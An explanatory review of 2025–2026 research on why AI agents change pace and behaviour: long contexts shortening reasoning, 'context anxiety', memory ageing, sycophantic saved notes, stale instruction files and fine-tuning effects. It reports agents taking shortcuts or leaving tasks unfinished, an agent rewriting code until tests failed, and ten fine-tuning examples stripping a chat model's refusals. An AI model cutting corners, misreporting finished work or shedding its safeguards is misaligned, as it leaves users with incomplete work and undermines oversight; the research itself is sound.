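In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, as the second question in a chat, or together with another problem in one message. The problems were 400 olympiad maths questions and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The models could use up to 80,000 tokens for reasoning in every setting, so lack of room can't explain the differences between settings.

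The table compares each model's results on a problem alone with its results in one of the other settings. (For paired problems, the token count is the average per problem.)

| Model and test | Added context | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, science | Earlier question | 12,927 → 3,334 | 89.6% → 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | Shakespeare | 10,762 → 3,711 | 78.3% → 57.6% |
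| gpt-oss-120b, science | Earlier question | 10,762 → 4,476 | 78.3% → 72.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | Second problem | 10,762 → 7,466 | 78.3% → 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | Shakespeare | 28,771 → 16,415 | 74.5% → 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, science | Earlier question | 11,121 → 4,669 | 81.6% → 73.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad | Earlier question | 29,615 → 30,421 | 74.8% → 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash produced 74% less reasoning, and its score fell by 0.9 points, or about two questions out of 198, so most of the missing reasoning was probably unnecessary. After the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b produced 66% less reasoning and its score fell by more than 20 points.

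Even within one model, the amount by which reasoning shrinks is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. gpt-oss-120b scored 72.5% with 4,476 tokens per problem when the problem came second in a chat, but only 64.0% with 7,466 tokens when it had two problems to solve at once. An operator who sees reasoning shrink by half therefore can't tell from that alone whether the answers are worse.

Unlike the other models, Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned slightly more about olympiad problems when they came second in a chat. On the science questions it reasoned less, like the others, using less than half its usual amount. The effect therefore depends on the kind of problem as well as the model.

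Models generally reasoned less as the added text grew longer. On MATH-500, a set of easier maths problems, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer text shortened it by about half. The change in tone that *ContextEcho* measured, by contrast, appeared early and then stayed level. Text less odd than Shakespeare had a similar effect. When Rodionov and colleagues used mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on olympiad problems was about as short (11,055 tokens, against 11,876 with Shakespeare).

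Accuracy fell mainly on harder problems. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, alone and after irrelevant text, and found little loss of accuracy on the ones the model usually solved. A developer who spot-checks an agent with easy tasks could miss the change.

### Which part of the reasoning disappears?

To find out which reasoning the models cut, Rodionov and colleagues located the point at which each model first stated a possible answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached that point after an average of 797 tokens when it saw the problem alone and 698 when irrelevant text came first, 12.4% sooner. The reasoning after that point shrank by 36.1%, from 2,624 tokens to 1,677. The difference was larger for Gemma 4 31B, which reached its first answer only 3% sooner but cut the reasoning that followed by more than half.

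Perhaps the solutions that the model wrote after the irrelevant text were simply tidier and needed less checking. A resampling test addresses this possibility:

1. The researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished and removed the last 64 tokens.
2. They put this same unfinished reasoning into different contexts and let the model write 64 new tokens.
3. They counted how often the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens.

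The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when the problem stood alone, 26% after 128 tokens of irrelevant text, and 46% after 16,000 tokens. Between the first condition and the last, its use of "wait" fell from 11% of cases to 5%, and its use of "but" fell from 46% to 20%. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the context must have caused the difference.

This result is less general than the paper suggests. Of the traces Gemma 4 31B had written after irrelevant text, 16.1% ended within the 64 tokens, whether or not that text was still in the context. An earlier question in the chat, however, roughly doubled the share to 32.9%.

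Overconfidence may be part of the explanation, since a model that is more certain has less reason to check its work. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B to rate its confidence in an unfinished solution, it gave the top rating to 41.2% of solutions when the context held only the problem, and to 85.4% of the same solutions when the context also held 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. However, the gap was much smaller when the model used a numerical scale (82.1% against 90.2%), and the researchers don't explain how the extra text raises confidence. They also read the model's reasoning and found no sign that the irrelevant Shakespeare text had confused it. The model sometimes remarked that the play was irrelevant and then carried on with the maths.

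### Does asking for more care help?

Removing the irrelevant text helped more than asking the model to check its work. At the end of Gemma's reasoning on the olympiad problems, Rodionov and colleagues added a sentence telling it to check everything again. With the Shakespeare text still in the context, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the text before the check, accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B gained less and stayed well below its usual score in both cases.

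A prompt that demanded maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b reason about 14% longer both with and without irrelevant text, so that text still cut its reasoning by 51%.

The researchers also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples that contained irrelevant text. Afterwards, such text hardly changed the length of the model's reasoning (2,806 tokens with it, 2,869 without), but accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with 3.1 points before the training. So shorter reasoning seems to explain only part of the loss of accuracy.

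None of these experiments used an agent. An agent's context is mostly its own work on the same project, some of which is useful. Rodionov and colleagues chose obviously irrelevant text to avoid confounding the test, and left realistic agent sessions to later research.

### What is "context anxiety"?

The best-known report about agents is Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), which describes how the model behaved in Devin, the company's coding agent. As the context filled up, the model summarised its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished because it believed it was almost out of room, even when plenty remained. Cognition's engineers called this "context anxiety". They also noticed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, although it gave very precise figures.

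Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough to stop the hurrying, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. The engineers also switched to a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens but limited each session to 200,000, and the model then worked normally.

If that observation is right, this problem has a different cause from the one in *Reasoning Shift*. The sessions could be just as long as before, and only the apparent limit had changed, so the cause would be the model's estimate of its remaining context rather than the amount of text. But Cognition published no figures for the comparison.

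An engineer at Anthropic reported the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and found that compaction did not fix it. According to the engineer, this is because the same agent continues from a summary instead of starting fresh. Anthropic's harness therefore cleared the context completely and started a new agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. This fixed the problem, but it made the harness more complicated and each run slower and more expensive. The new agent also had only the information in the note.

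With Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer could drop the resets because the model had "largely removed that behavior". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone. These reports all come from people building products. They may well be accurate, but none includes a rate, a comparison group or a test that outsiders could repeat.

### Experiments on running out of room

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied context anxiety in a controlled setting, but defined it more narrowly. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need at least 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the task was too big for them to complete.

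After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 points lower when the reasoning contained such statements. Correct answers with these statements were 54% longer than those without them, so this kind of worry doesn't always make a model quicker.

The researchers suggest that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. Models that expressed concern about the size of the task overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after each attempt, so the results can't show that the overestimate came before the model gave up. A model that is already struggling might also be more likely both to express this concern and to fail.

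Only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's failures in this study were of this kind, compared with 73.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This doesn't refute Cognition's report, because the study counted explicit statements about a puzzle, while Cognition's engineers saw an agent cut corners when it believed it was near its limit.

Newer models still differ in how they respond when their context fills up. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that could compact their own history while answering 90 research questions about US government finances. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the harness warned each model when its context was nearly full. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded by giving a final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and carried on. Opus 5.5's behaviour resembles the old complaint about Sonnet 4.5, but here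 the limit was real and the harness had just warned the model about it.

Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" in another sense, to mean compacting long before it is necessary. Their standard prompt told the models to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% and Opus 5.5 at 16%. At this limit and above, removing the instruction left Kimi and DeepSeek about 8 points behind a harness that compacted automatically, or about seven questions out of 90. GPT and Opus did not show a comparable loss of accuracy. The researchers note that Kimi K3's training penalised overly long runs, which may have taught it to save tokens even when it has room.

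### How can pace be measured?

The number of reasoning tokens is the simplest measure of pace, and most of the evidence so far relies on it. But many providers hide the reasoning text, and a token count doesn't distinguish useful checks from padding.

Counting the steps before the first edit avoids this problem because the count, like the number of files read per edit, comes from ordinary logs. In the example at the start, the agent opened six files before its edit in March and one in May. The count misses any checks after the edit, such as running the tests. Both measures depend heavily on the kind of task.

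A third measure is the point after which the agent's preferred action no longer changes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues call this point action commitment in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had the small model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. They stopped the reasoning at many points, forced the model to choose at once, and recorded which move had the highest probability.

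If aₖ is the preferred move at checkpoint k and K is the last checkpoint, commitment happens at

k* = min { k : aⱼ = a_K for every j ≥ k }

For example, the model's preferred moves at ten checkpoints might be left, up, up, right, and then up six times. It first prefers "up" at the second checkpoint but switches to "right" at the fourth, so it commits only at the fifth, halfway through.

Across 1,276 decisions, the model's median commitment point was 49% of the way through its reasoning, after it had changed its preference six times on average. In the 753 decisions where the model also announced its choice in words, its preference almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore think the model was still deciding when it had already settled on a move.

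The rest of the reasoning may still be useful. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct, the model switched in 62.5% of cases, even when it had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%. A later check that found a real mistake could presumably change the decision too.

This experiment also shows, on a small scale, behaviour changing while knowledge stays intact. The researchers separately asked the model about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Across 682 changes in the model's preferred move, the correctness of these answers changed only 14 times. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

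The commitment point is a fraction of the total reasoning length, so when reasoning gets shorter, a model can appear to decide later even though it acts sooner. If a model settles at token 500 of 1,000, its commitment point is 0.50. If it then drops 300 tokens of checking at the end, it still settles at token 500, but its commitment point becomes 0.71. Studies should therefore also report the number of tokens before and after commitment. Okcu and colleagues gave the model no history of earlier steps, so their results don't show whether a longer context moves the commitment point. Measuring it also requires access to the model's probabilities partway through its reasoning, which rules out most commercial agents.

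### What does more effort buy?

Reasoning effort also affects pace, as Claude Code's users found in March 2026 when its default effort level changed. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi-K3 on the same tasks at four effort levels (none, low, high and max). On customer-service tasks, the agent wrote more per turn as effort rose but took about the same number of turns. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it also took more turns.

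The researchers sorted the agent's reasoning and its visible actions into eight categories, such as planning, looking things up, verifying and recovering from errors. More effort did not just mean more of everything:

- In coding, the share of reasoning about verification grew most.
- In customer service, it was the share about looking up information.
- On two sets of general tool-use tasks, it was the share about interpreting what the tools returned.
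- The share spent on working out conclusions from information already available fell or barely changed on every set of tasks.

The mix of visible actions changed less than the mix of reasoning. But a longer coding run with the same mix of actions would still contain more checks, so an agent switched to lower effort may well run fewer tests even if it divides its time in much the same way.

Whether thinking less matters depends on the starting effort level. The success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort. Going from high to max used another 0.80 million tokens across the tasks with no measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went on tasks whose outcome didn't change. For this model, dropping from max to high would probably not hurt the success rate, but dropping from high to low would lower it a lot.

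The effort setting alone doesn't determine how much a model reasons. On the same tasks at the same setting, Kimi-K3 produced more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another. Changing the harness could therefore change an agent's pace considerably, even if the model and effort setting stay the same.

### When slower means less careful

An agent can also take more steps because it has forgotten what it did. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from training command-line agents. The harness was supposed to summarise long histories, but the requested summary length didn't fit the context limit, so 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The agents were left with a short fragment of their history, so they repeated work they had finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

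Anyone who judged pace by the number of turns would have concluded that these agents had become more thorough. This is limited evidence because the model's weights were also changing during training, which could have caused some of the increase.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) kept the model, prompt and tools fixed and changed only how much history the agent could see. With less history, agents took more steps and succeeded less often. The share of tasks they solved in all three attempts fell faster than the share they solved at least once, so they could still do many of the tasks, but less reliably.

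Losing earlier reasoning can also change what an agent does, as it did in Claude Code's caching bug. Zeng and colleagues sampled an agent's next action 16 times with and without all the reasoning from its previous turns. Removing the reasoning significantly changed the choice of action in 25.0% of turns on the coding tasks and 37.9% on a set of tool-use tasks. Removing only the parts that a judge had marked as redundant did so in 3.0% and 10.5% of turns. About 5% of turns would show a significant change by chance, so removing the redundant parts had no clear effect on individual turns in the coding tasks.

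Shortening a long context to make a model think more may also make it fail more often on long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents with their normal history, a compressed history and a history padded with extra text, on tasks of increasing length. Each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the normal history and 0.50 with the compressed one. If both agents completed 80% of the shortest tasks, the agent with its normal history would complete 41% of tasks sixteen times as long, and the agent with compressed history 20%. Padding also lowered success, but did not make it fall significantly faster as tasks grew longer. The study measured success rather than pace, but its results suggest that removing history indiscriminately can do more harm than leaving in text the agent doesn't need.

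Yang and colleagues recommend checking what an agent remembers after each compaction, and whether it repeats work, before treating a rise in turns as a fault to correct through training. Repeated lookups are a practical sign of repeated work because logs record them. If an agent opens the same unchanged file three times, the second and third readings raise its step count but don't make its work more careful, unless compaction has removed the file's contents from the agent's context and it needs them again.

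## What do saved memories and instruction files do to an agent over weeks?

If the provider changes nothing, an agent can differ from one week to the next only because of what the harness loads at the start of each session. Claude Code loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines (or 25 KB) of the model's own notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

The notes create a loop. The agent saves a note, a later session loads it, the note affects what the agent does, and what the agent does affects the next note. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the saving step as

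Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ)

Here Mₜ is the memory before session t, Hₜ is the conversation in that session, U is the memory software, and θ is its settings, including the model that writes the notes. The software builds each memory from the previous one, so a mistake can last as long as the note that contains it.

The changes can be improvements. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights that saved feedback on its past work succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single attempt as a version with a static document store. But notes can also make an agent less careful. In Tallam's experiment, a new self-description made the agent's style more decisive, and its thoroughness fell from 7.0 to 3.8. The decisive style persisted after the old description was restored, and thoroughness recovered only to 4.0.

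### Four kinds of ageing

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems on simulated histories of 50 sessions. The user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions. Later sessions add similar facts about other people, and some of the user's own details change. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions about the user, and a program checks the answers. The study distinguishes four kinds of ageing:

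- **Compression:** the system loses details when it writes or shortens the memory.
- **Interference:** the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out.
- **Revision:** the fact has changed, and the agent gives an old version.
- **Maintenance:** an operation such as replacing the model that writes the notes causes further losses.

The table shows the first three for four of the systems, all using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

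| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with an old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Summary, rewritten every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Notebook edited by the model | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

Systems that keep everything tend to return old versions of facts, while the summary loses facts that never changed. The notebook does well here because gpt-6-luna maintains it well. With the older gpt-4o-mini, 76% of the facts were missing from the notebook by session 50. When gpt-4o-mini replaced gpt-6-luna at session 30 and continued its notebook, the loss by session 50 was 18 points higher than without the switch.

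These figures don't measure how quickly a real agent ages. The simulation gives each changing detail 24 versions in 50 sessions, and real details, such as a user's coworking space, rarely change that often. The summaries also had a tight limit, about 2% of the history's length.

### One fact at ten checkpoints

In session 4, one simulated user mentions being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence and never brings it up again. At every checkpoint, Zhu and colleagues asked two agents which cosmetics brand the user likes.

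| Session | Summary, gpt-6-luna | Notebook, gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | VelvetEssence | VelvetEssence |
| 12, 16, 20 | VelvetEssence | MoonAura (a neighbour's brand) |
| 25, 30 | VelvetEssence | Doesn't know |
| 35 | Doesn't know | SparkSilhouette (a colleague's brand) |
| 40 | Doesn't know | LushLuxe (a roommate's brand) |
| 45 | PrismAura (wrong) | LushLuxe |
| 50 | Doesn't know | LushLuxe |

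As the summary grew, the line about VelvetEssence moved closer to the end, and by session 30 it was 93% of the way through. The summary then kept exceeding its word limit, and the software cut off the end.

The notebook led to an error earlier. Its note described VelvetEssence as a "store", so only the note about the neighbour mentioned cosmetics. The agent named the neighbour's brand even though the right name was still in its memory. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

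### Did the agent fail to store, find or use the fact?

To locate a failure, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. A₁ is the agent's accuracy in normal use. A₂ is its accuracy when it receives the relevant entries from its own memory, so that it doesn't have to find them. A₃ is its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. Then:

- retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
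- storage error = A₃ − A₂
- use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose the three accuracies are 60%, 80% and 97%. Of the 40 points of error, 20 come from retrieval, 17 from storage and 3 from use.

The same wrong answer can have different causes. In one case, six of seven systems named the bank linked to a friend's budgeting app instead of the one linked to the user's app. Three answered correctly once they received the right entries from their own memory, so better search would fix their mistake. The other three needed the original conversation, because their saved entries no longer connected the user's app to its bank.

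Use errors were rare. At session 50, the agents failed on only 2% to 3% of questions when they had only the original passages. The model could still do the task but lacked information from outside its weights. Users may not notice the problem, though. When the researchers asked for work that depended on a remembered fact, such as an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy was lower than for direct questions, and most of the failed replies still looked complete.

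The study mainly tests names and numbers, not verbosity, decision speed or instruction-following. A saved preference for short replies, which the study didn't test, could presumably disappear in the same way.

### When a user's claim becomes a note

A note can also turn one remark into a lasting habit. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call this persistent sycophancy. In one of their cases, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a method of cataloguing everything instead. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user doesn't mention the method when asking for a decluttering guide for clients, but the agent still tells the clients to catalogue every item.

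Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models in two personal-agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After a five-turn chat, they deleted the conversation but kept the notes, then asked three questions in a new chat. The agents saved the claim in 10.1% to 72.8% of runs, depending on the model and program.

Agents that had saved the claim relied on it in later answers in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% for agents that hadn't. These rates average four measures scored by another model. The second rate isn't zero because a question alone can lead a model to take the user's side. When the later questions came from a different domain, the rates were 43.4% and 17.8%. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note also made the claim sound more certain and authoritative than the user had.

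Newer models relied on the claims less, but saved notes still increased their reliance. For the latest models from four companies, the rate was 40.8% with a saved note and 16.8% without one.

The notes may not have caused the whole difference, because the agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they already found convincing. But differences between claims can't fully explain it either, because comparing runs of the same task still leaves a gap of 28.4 points.

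Mao and colleagues also tried to stop the agent from saving the claim. With MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction not to save it cut the save rate from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim from 35.3% to 29.3%. The study's figures imply that a saved note raised this model's reliance by about 23 points, so the 8.6-point drop in the save rate should have lowered overall reliance by about 2 points, not 6. The instruction probably also made the agent more sceptical, or made the remaining notes more cautious.

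Some of this may not be a fault. Some versions of the tasks present the claim as a method the user wants applied in future, and OpenClaw saved 77% of these claims but only 7% of those presented as passing opinions. An agent that saves such a method is doing what the user asked, even if the method is bad.

### Why do instruction files collect old rules?

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 public code repositories. The number of instructions per file grew by an average of 226%, while individual instructions got only slightly longer. The median growth was only about 19%, so a minority of fast-growing files must account for much of the average increase. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) similarly found that most files have few edits and a single maintainer.

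People were less likely to delete a rule the older it was. Chakrabarti models the chance that an edit to the file deletes a given rule as

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

where a is the rule's age in edits, s is about 0.072 and b is about 0.222. A rule that is one edit old has about a 5.8% chance of deletion, and a rule that is ten edits old has about 0.8%. At these rates, roughly three-quarters of rules would never be deleted individually. Most of the rules that did disappear (67.2%) went in mass rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions.

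Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule and then don't dare to remove it. People deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's, which supports this. A model based on the alternative explanation, that people delete bad rules early and keep good ones, fitted the data worse, though the difference was small with one of the two estimation methods.

If forgetting is the cause, writing down the reason for each rule should help. Chakrabarti tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 maintain a set of instructions for a writing task whose requirements it couldn't see. After each round, it saw which checks had failed and could add or delete instructions. In one version, it also wrote a comment beside each instruction, recording the failure that had prompted it. The software removed these comments before another copy of the model did the writing.

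After 51 rounds, the instruction sets without comments were 211.3% larger than necessary, and those with comments were 1.4% larger. Both versions met 44.0% of the requirements, so the shorter sets worked no better. Each task needed only two or three instructions, and the 51-round result comes from a single set of runs. A 15-round experiment with three sets of runs found a smaller difference, with instruction sets 56.0% larger than necessary without comments and 12.7% larger with them.

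A small test on real instruction files gave weaker results. Compliance was 44.2% with files that a model had pruned with the help of reconstructed reasons and 37.6% with files pruned without them, but it was already 42.1% with the original, unpruned files.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 74.0% of instructions have no recorded reason. HTML comments are a suitable place for reasons in Claude Code's instruction files, because Claude Code removes the comments before loading a file. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, saying that longer files reduce adherence, but McMillan's experiment found no such effect between 25 and 500 lines.

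### Noticing an outdated rule and following it anyway

An instruction file can also become outdated when the code changes and nobody updates the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of instruction files had never changed after they were created.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. In one, the file told the agent to report messages with "print", while all the existing code used a logging library. They asked Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project, and a script checked which convention the new code followed. Overall, 90.1% of the choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code.

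Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict only twice. It rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting old code, and the tests passed in every run.

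Xu and Wu attribute this to the file having more authority than the code. The harness presents the file to the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take over an agent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because an agent might follow such a clear sentence for other reasons. A more direct test would deliver the same rules as tool output and check whether the agent still follows them over the code.

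The agents' choice was also more reasonable than it looks, because an agent can't tell from the conflict alone whether the file is outdated. A file that requires "print" in a project full of logging could be old, or it could be new and written by a team that wants to switch. In this experiment the file was always the outdated source, but in a project halfway through a planned switch, the same sentence would make the agent copy the old code.

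### Has the agent drifted, or have its instructions?

An agent that obeys an outdated rule is still following its instructions, but those instructions no longer match what its operator wants. Measuring adherence can't reveal this problem, because it only checks whether the agent obeys the rule as written. Claude Code would have scored well on adherence in the runs where it wrote code that didn't match the project.

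Suppose the developer from the first example moves the project's tests to a server that runs them after each commit. The file still contains the rule "run the tests before every commit", so the agent keeps running them first, and every small fix takes ten minutes longer than it needs to. The agent is working exactly as it did in March, though the developer may complain that it has become slow. Reminding it of the rule would make things worse, so the developer needs to delete the line instead.

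Saved notes are different because they can change what the agent does on the same task. If the agent had noted in April that this developer dislikes waiting for tests, and had skipped them from then on, its behaviour would have drifted even though the instruction file stayed the same. Switching the notes off would show whether they are the cause. If the behaviour doesn't change and it matches the instruction file exactly, the file is the first thing to correct.

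## Can further training change behaviour and leave knowledge in place?

Further training can change a model's behaviour and leave its knowledge in place, at least for a while. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can make an old behaviour collapse within about a hundred steps, while the knowledge behind it lasts much longer. Continued training eventually damages the knowledge too. The model gives wrong answers in both cases, so a drop in its score doesn't show whether it has lost the knowledge or only the behaviour.

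Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It happens whenever a provider trains a new snapshot from an old one or a company adapts an open model for its own agent.

### Ten examples to break a habit, ten to restore it

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test. After they trained it on ten examples designed to make it an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%.

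Ten refusals could hardly teach a model from scratch what a harmful request is, so the model could probably recognise one all along. But the test contains only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also pass.

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of loss "spurious forgetting", and summarise the idea as

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Task alignment is the learned habit of applying knowledge to a particular kind of task, such as answering questions in a certain format. (The plus sign is loose. A model with all the knowledge and none of the habit scores close to zero, so multiplication would describe it better.)

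Their main experiment is more convincing because they controlled everything the model knew. They invented 200,000 people, each with six details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained a new model in three stages:

1. It read statements about 100,000 of the people.
2. It learned to answer questions about those same people, and got nearly all of them right.
3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

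In the first 150 steps of the third stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in the training, retrained each on half of the questions about the original people in a single pass, and tested it on the other half. The retraining therefore could not supply the answers to the test questions. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of the stage.

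### Why did freezing the lower layers help?

Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which the weights moved during training. The first 150 steps of the third stage changed much the same part of the weight space as the second stage had, which suggests that they were undoing the second stage's changes. Later steps moved the weights at nearly right angles to those changes, especially in the lowest layers, which process the text first.

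A change in a low layer alters the input to every layer above it. For a simplified network of L layers, the researchers showed that the total shift in the output is at most

L × ε × (1 + δ)^(L−1) × (size of the input)

where ε is the largest change to any layer's weights and δ limits the size of the weights themselves. When δ is small, this limit is roughly proportional to the number of layers that change. If training changes only five layers out of twelve, the limit falls by more than half. This makes it plausible that freezing layers helps, but it is an upper limit for a network much simpler than a real language model.

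In the experiment, freezing helped a lot but was no substitute for old examples:

| Method in the third stage | Accuracy on original people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Best alternative without stored examples | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Lowest seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| 20% of old examples replayed | 76.9% | 99.9% |
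| 50% of old examples replayed | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Even with frozen layers, the model could use less than half of its stored knowledge, since brief retraining had recovered 96% after plain fine-tuning. Freezing can also make new material harder to learn. When the researchers taught Llama-3-8B a series of new facts, freezing its lowest six layers reduced the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only the lowest layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised the rate to 70.9%.

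### What hides the old facts?

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. They also used invented people, divided into two groups. Group A's hometowns came from one half of a list of cities and group B's from the other half, and they split the remaining details the same way. After the model had learned both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from group B's half.

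Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in the training, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A declined slowly without collapsing.

The collapse happens because questions of the same type have similar representations inside the model. "The hometown of … is" has much the same pattern whoever the person is. When training pushes the answers for new people towards group B's cities, it pushes everyone else's answers the same way. In a simplified model of memory, Palit and colleagues write this as

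rate of change of hₐ = −α × δ̄

Here hₐ is the model's internal state for an old fact a, δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, and α (from 0 to 1) is how much the questions have in common. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so their internal states all move together.

Suppose the model scores possible hometowns for someone in group A, and gives Oslo 9, Lima 6 and Cairo 3. The correct answer is Oslo. Oslo and Lima are in group A's half of the list, and Cairo is in group B's. Fine-tuning then adds 8 points to every city in group B's half, so Cairo now has the highest score, 11. Oslo still scores higher than Lima, so the model still has the information that separates the right answer from the other cities in group A's half. Subtracting the 8 points puts Oslo first again. When Palit and colleagues did this subtraction in a trained model, the collapse disappeared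 and only the slow decline remained.

The recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed size. If the shared shift has size s and the part specific to one fact has size σ, the specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the total length. This fraction is 1 when there is no shift and 0.32 when the shift is three times as large as the specific part. The shrinkage eventually interferes with the new facts too, because the model has to tell the new people apart. Training then reduces the shift, and the old facts become usable again.

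Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. The model recovered its old knowledge by itself when the new facts were about invented people with random details, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest this is because a product's type partly predicts the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. If so, an operator can't count on old knowledge coming back by itself, because a company's training data will usually contain such regularities.

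Removing one direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is the best causal evidence that the problem was access to the facts, though it comes from a single small model.

### How long does the hidden knowledge last?

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice of language, which is closer to an agent's manner than facts about invented people are. They trained a small model on English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step.

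The model's internal grasp of French lasted longer. The researchers measured how differently it represented coherent French sentences and the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and this difference started to shrink only after about 100 steps. If they put French back into the training before then, the model wrote it again immediately, but after that point it relearned French much less easily.

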